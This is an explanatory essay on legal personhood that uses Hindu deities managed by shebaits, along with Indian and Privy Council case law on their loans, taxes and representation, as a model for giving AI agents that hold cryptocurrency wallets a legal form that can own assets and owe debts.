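# Legal persons that act only through human managers, as a model for AI agents that hold assets and owe debts

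## What a legal person is, and why it need not be able to act

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to own property, owe debts, sue or be sued in its own name. Adult humans, companies and states are legal persons, and so, in some countries, are Hindu deities and rivers. A deity cannot sign a lease or instruct a lawyer, so a human manager does these things in its name, and the law has needed rules on whose money the manager is spending and who may object. Some lawyers and officials now want a legal form for AI agents too. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a task over many steps and can buy, sell and make payments.

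Some AI agents already run businesses from day to day. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026, where an AI agent called Luna sets prices, chooses stock and hires staff. AI agents can also control money. Anyone who knows the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, a long secret number, can send the money in it anywhere without a bank checking who they are. In the standard design, according to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), possession of the key "equals unilateral control", and software can hold a key as well as a person can. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes, against the claim that a wallet makes an AI agent autonomous, that the operator can still switch off the servers it runs on.

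An AI agent can hold the key to a wallet, but it owns nothing and owes nothing, because the law treats AI systems as objects, like cars and pet dogs. That is so everywhere the law has ruled on the matter, according to Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, and some American states have passed statutes to keep it that way. An agent therefore needs a legal entity behind it to open a bank account or make a binding agreement, as *The Agent Economy* (2026) explains. In *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, a lawyer's note on such wallets, Hoppe (2026) argues that the main problem is that the software moves the money but never becomes answerable for what it does.

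Suppose an AI agent orders $20,000 of goods, takes delivery and does not pay. The seller cannot sue the software, so they have to find a person or company behind it and persuade a court that the order binds them. Usually there is someone to find, but Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes a possible exception, an automated newsletter that gathers articles, emails them to subscribers, takes payment and pays its own bills. If the record of who owns it disappeared, the newsletter would carry on as before. A supplier it had failed to pay would find a wallet with money in it but nobody who owed the debt.

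Fagan would give the software a new owner, in some cases the first party to get decrypted access to it and take custody. The alternative is to let the money belong to a legal person that cannot act for itself and appoint a human or a company as its manager. The law already does this for babies, who can own money but cannot manage it themselves.

### Owning, deciding and mattering

The word "person" covers several largely unrelated ideas. It can mean someone or something that has private-law rights and duties, and so can own, be owed and owe. It can also mean someone or something that can exercise those rights, by choosing to sell or to sue. In moral philosophy it usually means a being that can reason morally or that matters for its own sake, and many people would add that such a being must be conscious.

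If a woman leaves a house to her three-month-old granddaughter, the child owns it from that day. The tenants owe their rent to her, and if a careless builder next door cracks the wall, the claim for damages is hers too. She cannot exercise these rights herself, so her guardian signs the lease, banks the rent and hires the lawyer in her name. The house still belongs to her, not to the guardian.

Legal personhood and mental capacity do not always go together. A company can own assets and owe debts, though hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. A dog can suffer, and cruelty laws protect it for that reason, but it cannot be a party to a contract or a lawsuit. Slaves in the American South before the Civil War could reason and bargain as well as their owners, but the law treated them as property for most purposes.

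Alexander and colleagues make a related distinction between two kinds of legal person. Human beings are persons because of facts about their nature, and the law recognises them as such. Companies are what they call fictional persons, which the law creates largely to organise liability among the human beings involved. They treat the two categories as mutually exclusive. If that is right, giving an AI agent's assets a company-like status would settle nothing about the AI's dignity.

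Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, argues that an AI system can enter a contract without consciously understanding it, as long as the other party can rely on the system to adjust its later behaviour to what it signed. Kurki allows that a moral promise, unlike a legal contract, may require an inner life.

### Passive and active incidents

On the traditional view, anything that holds a legal right or duty, or has the capacity to hold one, is a legal person. In *Legal Personhood*, the legal theorist Visa Kurki (2023) objects that this view fits badly with what lawyers believe about particular cases. For example, animal welfare laws arguably give animals rights, yet lawyers do not class animals as legal persons. Kurki instead proposes a bundle theory, in which legal personhood consists of separate "incidents", meaning particular rights, duties and capacities.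 A typical legal person has most of them, and the law can grant some without the rest.

Active incidents of legal personhood require their holder to act, while passive ones do not. Kurki explains the difference by comparing an infant named Mari with an adult named Solveig.

| Incidents | What they include | Mari, an infant | Solveig, an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive: basic position | Protection of life, liberty and body; owning property; being owed things, for instance under a contract; not being anyone's property | Yes | Yes |
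| Passive: remedies | Standing in court; the status of a crime victim; suffering harm that the law recognises | Yes, through a representative | Yes |
| Active: competence | Running one's own affairs without a representative, for instance by making contracts | No | Yes |
| Active: responsibility | Answering for wrongs in criminal law, in tort (the law of compensation for harm) and elsewhere | No | Yes |

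Debts, which are what a creditor of an AI agent cares about, do not fit neatly into this scheme. Kurki lists the bearing of contractual duties on the active side, but also accepts that Mari can incur such duties, which her representative will then carry out for her. When the girl's tenant moves out and wants the deposit back, the girl owes the debt and the guardian pays it out of her money. So a legal person that can do nothing at all can still owe debts, provided that somebody else has the job of paying them and there is property to pay from.

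An AI agent with a wallet is nearly the opposite of an infant. It can negotiate, order and pay, but it has none of the capacities in the passive rows. A legislature that wanted the agent's debts paid could make a company or a fund the owner of the assets and let the software place the orders, without giving the software the legal status of a responsible adult.

Kurki argues that a legal person must at least have interests, so that things can go well or badly for it, and therefore denies that idols are legal persons, although courts have held that they are. Much of this dispute is about how best to describe an arrangement that everyone agrees is valid law. The dispute matters little to a creditor, who needs a named party that a court will treat as owning the assets and owing the debts.

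### What "without rights" can mean

An AI agent that has debts must also have some rights if it is to pay them. Ownership is a right, or on Kurki's account a bundle of rights. Being owed money is also a right. If Maria owes Ali money, Ali has a right that matches her duty, and he can demand payment or release her from the debt. If a shop run by an AI agent could hold no such rights, its customers would owe nobody for what they bought, and it would never have anything with which to pay its suppliers.

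The law has imposed duties on people to whom it gave almost no rights. Kurki's 2019 chapter gives the example of American slaves, whom the courts held criminally responsible though they were generally not legal persons. Courts could punish slaves but could not get compensation from them, because someone who cannot own property has nothing to hand over. Kurki concludes that the law must likewise let an AI system own something before it can make the system pay damages. A legal person with duties and no property rights would be "judgment-proof", the lawyers' term for a defendant with too few assets to pay what a court orders.

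Two things can be withheld from a legal person. The first is fundamental rights, meaning constitutional or human rights such as liberty, equality and religious freedom, as opposed to the private-law rights to own, contract and sue. Kurki observes that, as a broad generalisation, companies in Europe fall outside fundamental-rights law, though they can own property and owe debts like anyone else. US courts, however, have given corporations some constitutional rights. The two kinds of rights can therefore be separated, but the separation is not automatic. An American legislature that created a new kind of legal person for AI agents would do well to write the limits into the statute, and would still rely on courts to respect them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) makes a similar division between accountability and guarantees of welfare and rights.

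The law can also withhold the power to decide for oneself. A teenager may own money while a parent keeps some control over how she spends it. Similarly, a human or company could have authority to cancel an AI agent's contracts afterwards, an arrangement that Kurki's chapter calls dependency. This creates a risk for anyone who deals with the agent, so a seller who knows that the manager may cancel the sale will want some protection.

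### Whose money, and whose duty

Nearly every arrangement of this kind uses three further legal devices. The simplest is the separate fund, a set of assets that the law keeps apart so that only certain creditors can reach them. The teenager's savings are one. If her father goes bankrupt, his creditors cannot take them unless he moved his own money into her account to cheat those creditors. The trading software at an investment bank has no money of its own. Every trade it makes is the bank's trade, and the bank is liable for it with all its assets. A separate fund need not be a legal person. A trustee can be its legal owner and have a duty to use it for somebody else's benefit.

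Limited liability means that a company's owners lose no more than they put in. If Mary puts $10,000 into a company, Mary Inc., and it ends up owing $50,000, its creditors can take what the company has but normally cannot take Mary's house, so they may lose at least $40,000. Roman law had something similar in the *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave trade with. The master owned whatever the slave acquired and was liable to the slave's creditors only up to the value of the fund. He could also take the fund back whenever he liked. Creditors of an AI agent face a similar risk, since the agent's fund is worth little as security if its operator can empty it before a lawsuit. A draft Delaware law on companies run by AI agents, which had not been introduced by mid-November 2026, addresses part of this risk. According to *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay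 and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), the company's single member is safe from its debts unless the member fails to give it enough capital, or uses it for fraud or a wilful violation of law. This is the promoters' account, since Nay runs the company leading the project and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

A manager owes a duty of loyalty, which means using the property for the legal person or the beneficiaries it is meant for, and not for private gain. A guardian who sells the girl's house to a cousin at half its value breaks this duty, even if the paperwork is done competently. Company managers also owe a duty of care, which concerns how diligently they work. As software takes over business decisions, Fagan expects the human manager to look less like a director, who exercises business judgment, and more like a trustee, whose main task is to keep the property safe. The law would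 then focus less on the manager's judgment and more on whether the manager had protected the property. The duty of loyalty is only useful if somebody can enforce it, and the infant, a deity or a fund of cryptocurrency cannot.

Any arrangement for a legal person or fund that cannot act for itself can therefore be tested with four questions: who owns the property, who acts, who pays the debts, and who can call the manager to account? In the case of the baby with the house, she owns it, her guardian acts, and the debts of the house are paid out of her property. If the guardian steals from her, a court can step in at the request of a next friend, a person the court allows to sue on behalf of someone who cannot. In the case of Fagan's lost newsletter, nobody can say who owns it, the software acts, and a creditor gets paid only if the software happens to pay. There is no manager to call to account.

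## The Hindu deity as owner, debtor and taxpayer

In 1899 Ram Kristo Naskar of Calcutta made a will that left property to two Hindu deities on the land beside his house. He named his two adopted sons as shebaits, the managers of a deity's property and worship, and gave them detailed instructions for spending the income. Half a century later the tax office tried to tax that income. The dispute reached the Supreme Court of India, where Justice Ramaswami (1969), in *Yogendra Nath Naskar vs Commissioner Of Income-Tax, Calcutta*, had to decide who the taxpayer was. Judges in India and London had by then faced versions of that question for a century, usually because a manager had leased, pledged or taken for himself property that he was only supposed to look after.

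### How a deity comes to own land

A donor can do what Naskar did without a trust or a company. In the Dakor temple case, *Manohar Ganesh Tambekar And Ors. vs Lakhmiram Govindram And Ors* (1887), Justice West of the Bombay High Court held that under Hindu law a person may declare a religious or charitable purpose and give property directly to it. English law would require a trustee to own the property, a requirement West thought peculiar to modern England. Ramaswami compares the Hindu rule with late Roman law, in which leaving property for the care of the sick created a new owner, the hospital.

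The donor declares the purpose of the gift in a rite called *sankalpa* and gives up ownership in another, *utsarga*. Careful founders also write down their terms. The Supreme Court's *Deoki Nandan v. Murlidhar* (1956) concerned Sheo Ghulam, a childless villager who had built a temple and in 1919 willed his lands to its deity, Radhakrishnaji. Half the income was to support his wives while they lived. The managers could not sell or mortgage the land, and they had to keep accounts, bank any surplus and use it to buy more land in the deity's name. A committee of four, two of them from outside the family, was to oversee the arrangement.

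It is harder to say exactly what owns the land after that. According to Ramaswami, the owner is the deity as a symbol of the donor's purpose. Ramaswami rejects the carved image as owner because the theory that consecration turns an image into a legal person has been discredited, and rejects God because no supernatural being can be a person in law. The idea of the deity as a symbol comes from B. K. Mukherjea, who wrote a treatise on Hindu endowments. Mukherjea saw a difficulty in saying that a purpose owns a field, but none in treating an object that stands for the purpose as the owner. People can identify the endowment by its image, much as they identify a company by its name.

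In *Ram Jankijee Deities and Ors. v. State of Bihar and Ors* (1999), who kept some farmland depended on this theory. In December 1950 Sukhram Das, the head of a religious house, signed two deeds giving land to two deities in separate temples, a little over 81 acres by the court's figures. Bihar later capped the land that one owner could keep and took the surplus. The Collector, the district's chief revenue official, allowed the deities one quota between them because a single committee managed everything. A High Court judge reached the same result, reasoning that one of the deities did not appear in the scriptures and so could not be given land.

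The Supreme Court allowed two quotas, treating the deities as separate owners even though they shared a manager. The deities kept 75 acres and the state got five. Justice Banerjee wrote that there cannot be a fake deity, since divinity is presumed once people have carried out the rites of consecration. Banerjee also relied on a Patna case in which four deities had shared one temple and one deed. The judges there applied the statute's definition of a family as a person with a spouse and minor children, and found that even if the goddess Parvati counted as Shiva's wife, there were still three households. By the same logic, a lender to one deity should have no claim on another's land, though neither case involved a lender.

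### The shebait's powers and duties

Attendants look after a consecrated image as servants would look after the master of a house. They sweep the temple, bring flowers and food, change the image's clothes and put it to rest. The shebait is responsible for this care, as well as for collecting the rent and hiring lawyers, and may employ a priest for the rites. In *Pramatha Nath Mullick v. Pradyumna Kumar Mullick And Anr* (1925), the Privy Council, which heard final appeals from British India, held that a Hindu idol can sue and be sued. The person in charge of the idol has the powers that the manager of an infant heir's estate would have.

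In that case, three brothers took yearly turns worshipping the family idol. One moved it to his own house for his turns, and in 1917 another objected. Counsel argued in the court below that the brothers' father had owned the idol outright and could have thrown it into the river. The Privy Council refused to treat the idol as a mere movable chattel. It held that the idol's will about its location, as expressed by its shebait, must prevail, provided that the family could still worship properly. This "will" is the shebait's decision. Calling it the idol's lets a court ask whether the decision served the worship, which it would have no reason to ask about ordinary property.

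A shebait possesses the deity's land without owning it, and this can decide a lawsuit. In 1891 the head of a monastery leased land in Madura permanently to a near relative for 24 rupees a year. He died soon afterwards, and the monastery's later managers discovered the lease only in 1908. The relative's side argued that the head had been a trustee. An Indian statute gave an endowment only twelve years to recover land that a trustee had transferred for value, and that period had long since passed.

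In *Vidya Varuthi Thirtha vs Balusami Ayyar* (1921) the Privy Council held that the head of a Hindu monastery was not a trustee in the English sense. An English trustee owns the trust property, but nobody had ever conveyed the monastery's land to its head. A Hindu deity or religious institution can receive gifts and hold property itself, and the person in charge, whatever his title, is only its custodian and manager, usually with a right to some of the income. The manager of a waqf, a Muslim endowment, does not own its property either. The judges added that these managers are still liable for maladministration, as a trustee would be.

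As a general rule, a manager who grants a permanent lease of the deity's land at a fixed rent breaches their duty, even if the rent is fair at the time, because the deity would lose any later rise in the land's value. The exception is unavoidable necessity. In 1876 the Privy Council upheld a permanent lease because the money was needed to repair and finish a temple and could not be raised any other way.

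When a manager misbehaves, somebody has to bring the case, and at Dakor only the managers had access to the money. About 150 hereditary temple servants had been dividing the offerings among themselves. They said they owned the idol for all secular purposes and had a purely moral duty to worship it. One of them told the court that the shrine belonged to the idol while it was present and to the servants in its absence. West thought this a strange confusion, because the servants treated the idol as a god when they invited gifts and as a block of stone when they kept them.

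Their own past statements also counted against them. In 1861 they had asked the government to excuse them from income tax, arguing that the offerings were primarily the idol's property, and in 1878 their lawyer had conceded that debts incurred for the idol took priority over their own claims. West held them answerable as trustees even if they had never consciously accepted a trust. The district judge was to take accounts going back to 1872, recover what had gone missing and draw up a scheme for running the temple.

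The plaintiffs were mostly priests who guided pilgrims through the ceremonies and lived partly on their gifts. The district judge had dismissed their suit because they were not joint trustees, and because the one plaintiff with a recognised interest was suing out of spite. West let the case proceed, holding that anyone with an interest in the worship could sue, even out of spite. He reasoned that the courts may interfere because the state recognises an artificial person only on condition that the courts can control the use of its funds. A deity's legal personality therefore comes with court supervision, at least in principle, though at Dakor the accounts were fifteen years behind before anyone ordered them.

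Land registers can help protect a deity's property from its managers. In Madhya Pradesh, priests had been selling and mortgaging temple land that the records showed under their own names, and the state government told its officials to delete those names. An association of 251 priests went to court, claiming ownership. The Supreme Court of India upheld the deletion in *State of Madhya Pradesh v. Pujari Utthan Avam Kalyan Samiti* (2021). The court held that only the deity's name belongs in the ownership column, because the deity owns the land and also occupies it through its servants and managers. A priest's name can appear, if at all, under remarks.

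A priest is in a weaker position than a shebait because he is usually the shebait's employee. The court still described him as a manager, with no power to sell or mortgage, who can lose the position if he neglects the worship or the land. The state had also wanted to enter the Collector as manager, but the judges allowed that only for temples that belong to the state. A buyer or lender who searches the register will therefore find an owner who cannot have signed the papers, which is a strong reason to ask what authority the person selling or mortgaging the land has.

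### When a loan binds the deity

The rule on a deity's debts began with an 1856 Privy Council case about a child's estate. According to Legal Vidhiya's short note *Hunoomanpersuad Pandey v. Mussumat Babooee Munraj Koonweree*, a widow acting as guardian of her infant son mortgaged his estate to pay overdue land revenue, for which the government might otherwise have confiscated it. When the son grew up, he challenged the mortgage, saying she had no power to burden his property.

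The Privy Council held that a manager may charge an infant's estate only in a case of need or for the estate's benefit, judged by what a prudent owner would do. The lender must inquire into the need for the loan and satisfy himself as well as he can that the manager is acting for the estate. If he does this honestly, the loan binds the estate even if the need did not exist, and he does not have to check how the manager spends the money. Mismanagement that led to the debt does not count against him unless he took part in it.

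Nineteen years later the Privy Council applied the rule to a deity in *Prosunno Kumari Debya And Anr v. Golab Chand Baboo* (1875). The shebait, Rajah Baboo, had spent the income from the deity's land on his own pleasures. He then borrowed 4,000 rupees for the idol's expenses and temple repairs, and later signed a bond for another 2,700, partly to pay for a lawsuit about the land. The lender won two judgments. Rajah Baboo promptly appointed his wife and nephew as shebaits in his place, and they sued to free the land from the judgments, arguing that the debts were his personally.

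They lost, because the judges reasoned that a shebait must be able to borrow for worship, repairs and the defence of the property, or the estate could go to ruin for lack of money. Successive shebaits represent the same property, so a judgment for a proper debt of one binds the next. Otherwise any shebait could cheat his creditors by handing over the office, as Rajah Baboo had tried to do, and nobody would lend to a temple in trouble. The courts still had to make sure that the earlier judgments were free of fraud and that the judges in those cases had examined what the money was for. Under a Madras ruling of 1879, which the Privy Council later quoted in *Vidya Varuthi*, the head of a monastery takes on his predecessor's proper debts only up to the value of the assets he receives.

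The judgments let the lender collect only from the rents and profits of the deity's land, a narrower remedy than an ordinary creditor had. A lower court, after consulting its expert on Hindu law, had refused to enforce Rajah Baboo's pledge of the land itself, and the Privy Council left that refusal in place. It did not decide whether the land could ever be sold for such a debt, or whether the court should set aside part of the rents for worship while the lender was being paid. West's judgment in the Dakor case suggests another source of payment, since Hindu law allowed the sale of superfluous articles, though not land, to pay debts.

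What counts as need was again in dispute in the Privy Council case *Niladri Sahu v. Mahant Chaturbhuj Das And Ors* (1926). The head of a monastery in Puri had built lodging houses for wealthy pilgrims. The buildings cost only 9,337 rupees, but he had borrowed at 2 per cent a month or more, partly to pay for worship, and by 1906 he owed 25,000 rupees. He borrowed that sum from a new lender at 1 per cent a month and mortgaged the deity's land. By 1920 the debt had grown to 43,114 rupees, and the lender sued.

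The Indian courts gave the lender a judgment against the man alone, reasoning that a loan had to meet a dire need that could not wait and that guest rooms for rajas did not qualify. The Privy Council disagreed. It held that the immediate cause of the borrowing is what matters, and here that was the ruinous interest on the old loans. Similarly, in Rajah Baboo's case the temple had needed money at the time, whatever the shebait had done with its income before.

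There is a weakness in this reasoning. If the old loans had never bound the deity, the ruinous interest was the manager's problem, and refinancing it relieved only him. A shebait could then turn a bad personal debt into the deity's debt simply by borrowing again at a better rate. The judges had some answer on the facts. The buildings seemed to be attracting more and richer worshippers, and part of the money had gone on ordinary worship. Nobody could say how much, because the manager pleaded illness and withheld his accounts. ("But his books were not ill," the judgment remarks.)

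The order was also more cautious than the reasoning. The manager, who had personally promised to repay, had to pay first. If he failed, the trial court would decide how much of the debt properly belonged to the endowment, and a receiver would collect the rents. The lender would get the manager's own share of the rents, after an allowance for his maintenance. The order protected the endowment's share to that extent, even though the judges had accepted the reason for the loan.

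### A loan for the roof and a loan for the shebait

Suppose a deity owns farmland that brings in 300,000 rupees a year, and daily worship costs 180,000. After the monsoon damages the temple roof, Ramesh, the shebait, asks Kavita for a loan of 500,000 rupees to repair it. She inspects the damage, reads the builder's estimate, checks that the temple has no savings and lends the money, and the builder repairs the roof. Ramesh then dies, and his successor refuses to pay.

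Kavita can recover the loan from the deity's rents. Leaving interest aside, this would take 20 months if the court gave her all the rents, and more than four years if it protected the daily worship and gave her only the surplus of 120,000 a year. She could not count on selling the land to recover the money sooner. If Ramesh had also promised personally to repay, as the manager in Puri had, she could claim against his estate as well.

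If Ramesh instead tells Kavita that the 500,000 rupees are for his daughter's wedding, the deity owes nothing, however valuable its land. Ramesh has savings of 80,000 rupees, so Kavita stands to lose 420,000. If the endowment gives him personally a share of the rents, she may be able to claim some of that, as in the Puri case. Most real disputes fall between these two loans.

| What the money was for | The deity's rents | Ramesh |
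|---|---|---|
| The roof | Pay | Pays too if he promised to personally |
| The roof, which leaks because Ramesh spent the repair money | Pay, unless Kavita had a hand in the misspending | Answers to the deity for the money he misspent |
| The roof, according to Ramesh, but he spends it on the wedding | Pay, if Kavita inquired honestly beforehand | Answers to the deity for the loan |
| The wedding, as Kavita knows | Do not pay | Pays as far as his own property goes |

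In the third row, the manager is dishonest, and the lender and the deity are both innocent. The law puts the loss on the deity if the lender took reasonable care. This makes sense only if somebody can then recover the money from the manager. If Ramesh has spent it and owns nothing, the endowment bears the loss, which in practice falls on the people who worship there.

The rule also makes the lender do the checking. That is manageable for a roof, which Kavita can inspect in an afternoon, but a wholesaler who gets forty small orders a day from a shop run by an AI agent could not look into the need for each one. A legislature that applied the rule to AI agents would have to replace the inquiry with something quicker, perhaps a public statement of what the agent may buy and up to what amount.

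### The deity as taxpayer

For years the tax office had taxed the shebaits on the deities' income, treating them as trustees. For the tax years 1950–51 and 1951–52, Naskar's sons, as shebaits, objected that there was no trust, and an appeal officer set the assessments aside. Their objection fits what the Privy Council had said about shebaits in 1921. For the next two years the tax officer instead assessed the deities themselves, each as an "individual", with the tax to be collected through the shebaits.

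In the Calcutta High Court's *Commissioner Of Income Tax vs Jogendra Nath Naskar And Anr* (1963), Justice Mukharji began by observing that critics were calling the gods tax-dodgers, though the real culprits were said to be their human deputies. The shebaits had a respectable argument that a deity was not an "individual" taxable under the Income Tax Act of 1922. The word normally means a human being, and the new Act of 1961 listed individuals and "every artificial juridical person" separately, which suggests that "individual" did not already include artificial persons.

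Ramaswami held that "individual" in the older Act included a deity. The Supreme Court had previously read the word to include a university or a bar council, and he reasoned that the 1961 Act merely made explicit what the older Act had meant. This reasoning is a little hasty, because the 1961 Act lists individuals and artificial juridical persons separately, and a list that does this usually treats the two as different. The 1961 Act settled the matter for later years.

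Ramaswami also reasoned more generally, without relying on either statute, that since the law lets a deity own property, collect rent and defend its title in court, there was no reason in principle to exempt it from tax. The same reasoning would defeat the Dakor servants' 1861 plea that the offerings belonged to the idol and that idols pay no tax.

### Kurki's objection

Kurki argues that the deity is not a legal person, because a legal person must have interests that ultimately matter and a temple idol has none. If the temple roof falls in, the worshippers are worse off but the idol is not. On this view, the rights that courts credit to the idol really belong to its worshippers.

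In the Indian case *Deoki Nandan*, Justice Venkatarama Ayyar wrote that the idol owns property only "in an ideal sense", since it cannot use, enjoy or protect what it has. He quoted the ancient commentator Sabara Swami, who considered "land of the gods" a figure of speech because gods do not use land as they wish. Ayyar concluded that the true beneficiaries are the worshippers.

This point decided the case, because Sheo Ghulam's nephew, who was managing the temple, insisted that it was private, and the court had to ask which worshippers Sheo Ghulam had wanted to benefit. Sheo Ghulam had no children, he had put outsiders on the committee, and villagers had worshipped there freely, so the court held that the temple was for the public. Singh (2025), in *Juristic Personhood and Property*, goes further and argues that giving personhood to an idol amounts to giving rights to the community behind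 it.

The judges still treat the deity as a legal person because it is useful. West explained that personifying an institution gives it a centre, so that courts can apply the ordinary rules to it as they do to an infant or a lunatic. He pointed out that merchants use the same device in their accounts. The worshippers would make an awkward owner because they come and go and many are not yet born. West also noted that under English law, a fluctuating and undefined group cannot own property unless it is incorporated in some form. If the worshippers were the owner, Kavita would have to sue all of them for the price of her roof, and the Bihar land official would have had to decide how many quotas a congregation gets and whether someone who prays at both temples counts twice.

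Kurki could answer that a trust would solve these problems without treating idols as persons. It would solve many of them, since a trustee can own the land, borrow for the roof and pay the tax. But the Dakor servants and the monastery's relative in Madura both stood to gain if the human manager was treated as the owner, and the courts could refuse them because the law already recognized another owner. Kurki is right about whose interests the arrangement serves, but the objection gives a court little reason to abandon it.

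In one respect, however, judges have treated the idol as more than a convenient name for its worshippers. In *Pramatha Nath Mullick*, three brothers were arguing about their own rights, and the Privy Council noticed that the result might vitally affect the idol, which had no representative in court. It sent the case back to Calcutta, where the court was to appoint a disinterested next friend to represent the idol. The women of the family, who could worship the idol but not manage it, were also to become parties, and a scheme was to regulate the worship. If the idol were only a name for its worshippers, a lawsuit among all of them would not need a separate representative for it.

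## Who speaks for the deity: the Ayodhya judgment and disputes over managers

The Mullick idol needed a next friend because the brothers in court were arguing only about their own rights. Choosing a representative is harder when several groups claim to act for the same deity. This happened in Ayodhya, in northern India, where Hindus and Muslims disputed 1,500 square yards of land that many Hindus believe is the birthplace of the god Ram. A mosque, the Babri Masjid, had stood there for more than four centuries when a crowd demolished it on 6 December 1992. The Supreme Court of India ended the litigation with a unanimous five-judge judgment, *M Siddiq (D) Thr Lrs v. Mahant Suresh Das & Ors* (2019).

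### The suit of 1989

One night in December 1949, Hindu activists broke into the mosque and installed idols of Ram and Sita. A magistrate took control of the site a few days later, and a receiver took charge of it in January 1950. A worshipper then sued for the right to pray there undisturbed. The Nirmohi Akhara, a Hindu religious order, sued to manage the shrine as its shebait. The Sunni Central Waqf Board, which is responsible for Muslim endowments, sued to get the site back as a mosque. None of these suits included the deity as a party.

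On 1 July 1989 Deoki Nandan Agarwal, a retired High Court judge, filed a fifth suit. The first plaintiff was the deity, Bhagwan Sri Ram Virajman, and the second was the birthplace itself. Agarwal was the third plaintiff and the next friend of the other two. The plaintiffs asked the court to declare that the whole site was Ram's birthplace and to stop anyone from obstructing a new temple.

The deity's separate status mattered first for the time limits on suing. The Nirmohi Akhara had six years to sue from January 1950 but waited more than nine, so the Supreme Court held its claim out of time. The deity sued almost four decades after the receiver took over and was still in time. The court agreed with Agarwal that the Hindu parties to the earlier suits were pursuing their own interests and leaving the deity's unprotected. A legal person can therefore still sue after the people around it have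 run out of time. This helps a deity with neglectful managers, but it also means a defendant can be sued after thinking the dispute was over.

### A deity, but not its birthplace

Even the Waqf Board's lawyer, Rajeev Dhavan, conceded that the deity was a juristic person. The court still had to explain what it was recognising as a person, because nobody had produced a deed giving the deity property. As in the Naskar tax case, it held that the law was personifying a purpose, here continued worship. Hindus had worshipped at the site for centuries, so the purpose was clear without a deed.

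On this view, a deity can exist in law without its idol. A man who died in 1890 left property for the worship of an image of Kali, which his trustees did not consecrate until 1894. The Calcutta High Court upheld the gift. In a later case, a river swept away an idol that a maharaja had endowed. He set up a new one, but the family that held land in return for performing the worship refused to serve it, arguing that the endowment had ended when the old idol was lost. The court held that the endowment continued. Creditors of an AI agent would want a similar rule, because otherwise its operator could replace the AI model and tell them that their debtor no longer existed.

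The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the birthplace was itself a deity because devotees worshipped the ground. If so, nobody else could own or possess any of it, no court could divide it, and the Muslims' long occupation could never give them a right to it. Dhavan replied that this would put the land beyond the reach of ordinary law because of one community's belief. He also pointed out that nobody had made the argument before 1989.

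The Supreme Court rejected the argument that the land itself was a legal person, though it accepted that the belief was sincere. Granting the land that status would have extinguished every competing claim solely on the basis of one side's faith. The judges also found that the plaintiffs' lawyers had quoted the older cases selectively. In an Oudh case about a monastery, for example, the legal person was the religious institution, and the monastery's buildings and villages were its property.

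The judges reasoned that courts create legal persons to solve practical problems, and that a new person should have only the rights the solution requires. They compared this to how courts sometimes disregard a company's separate personality when it no longer serves its purpose. As a legal person, the deity could claim the land but still had to prove its claim like anyone else, whereas making the land itself a legal person would have decided the case before anyone looked at the evidence.

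The court found on the evidence that the Hindu side had the better claim to possession, and ordered the central government to set up a trust to receive the site. It also held that Muslims had wrongly lost their mosque and ordered the authorities to give the Waqf Board five acres elsewhere in Ayodhya.

A year before the judgment, The Caravan's *False Idols* (2018) asked how an idol that activists smuggled into a mosque could come to embody a pious purpose. The court's answer is fair on the deity's existence, since travellers had recorded Hindu worship at the site in the eighteenth century. It is less satisfying on the land, because smuggling in the idol was one of the wrongs for which the court awarded the Muslims land elsewhere.

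The distinction between the deity and its birthplace also matters for AI agents. A statute could make an agent's fund a legal person so that creditors could sue it. If the statute also barred anyone else from ever owning or seizing the money in the fund, it would repeat the mistake the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the court to make, and creditors would be worse off than before.

### When the manager is missing or disloyal

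A legal person without a known manager cannot receive a summons. In 2007 a judge in the state of Jharkhand summoned the gods Ram and Hanuman to appear in person in a case about land that one side said belonged to them. The letters came back because the addresses were incomplete. *Plaintiff Deities* (Berti 2016) describes the case and notes that the High Court of Himachal Pradesh alone had at least twenty pending cases with a village god or goddess as a main party.

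The Nirmohi Akhara, a religious order, claimed to be the shebait, or manager, of the deity at Ayodhya. It could show no formal appointment, so it relied on the rule that someone who has in fact been acting as shebait can have the powers of one. The rule protects the deity's property, which needs somebody to look after it even if the paperwork is defective. The claimant must have had exclusive possession and complete control, without interruption, for long enough. The court found that the Akhara had mostly helped pilgrims, had managed only from time to time, and had constantly faced challenges from others. It therefore held that the Akhara was not the shebait, but told the government to give the Akhara a role in the new trust.

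Actual control can also count against a manager. If someone acting as shebait claims the property as their own, the law treats them as a trespasser. A similar rule would suit AI agents, since an operator who holds the keys to an agent's wallet may well deny being its manager when a bill arrives. The law could impose a manager's duties on whoever has actual control, even if no one appointed them.

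If a deity has no lawful shebait, a worshipper may sue in its name, as Agarwal did. A worshipper may also sue if the shebait acts against the deity. The leading case is *Bishwanath v. Radha Ballabhji* (1967), in which a manager had sold the deity's property and a worshipper sued to get it back. The Supreme Court allowed the suit, reasoning that when an idol's guardian abandons it, someone with an interest in the worship can protect it, as they could a child. The worshipper may act only in that dispute and does not become the new shebait.

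Suppose Ramesh, the shebait who borrowed money for the temple roof, sells his cousin one of the deity's fields, worth two million rupees, for 500,000. Ramesh is unlikely to sue to undo his own sale. Meena, who prays at the temple, can sue as the deity's next friend, and if she wins, the field returns to the deity, not to her. If the cousin objects that a rival buyer is paying Meena's legal bills, the Ayodhya judgment requires the court to examine her motives and her ability to represent the deity. The court can also do this on its own initiative. If it is not satisfied with her, it can appoint a neutral next friend, as the Privy Council ordered for the Mullick idol.

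This check depends on how closely judges look. According to The Caravan, all the next friends who followed Agarwal in the Ayodhya case had links to the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh or the Vishwa Hindu Parishad, two Hindu nationalist organisations. A next friend can evidently have strong political reasons for wanting the deity to win. The essay also argues that companies are easier to hold to account than idols, because their managers answer to human shareholders, while nobody can find out what an idol wants.

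Berti's main example shows how hard that question can be to settle. At a yearly festival in the Kullu valley, villagers carry their gods beside a royal chariot, and two groups fight over the place of honour on its right. Each group says its god is pushing them there. In 2001 the head of a former royal family had many village gods consulted through their mediums, but the gods disagreed. When the temple administrators held a vote, the losing side replied that human voting could not decide the rules of the gods.

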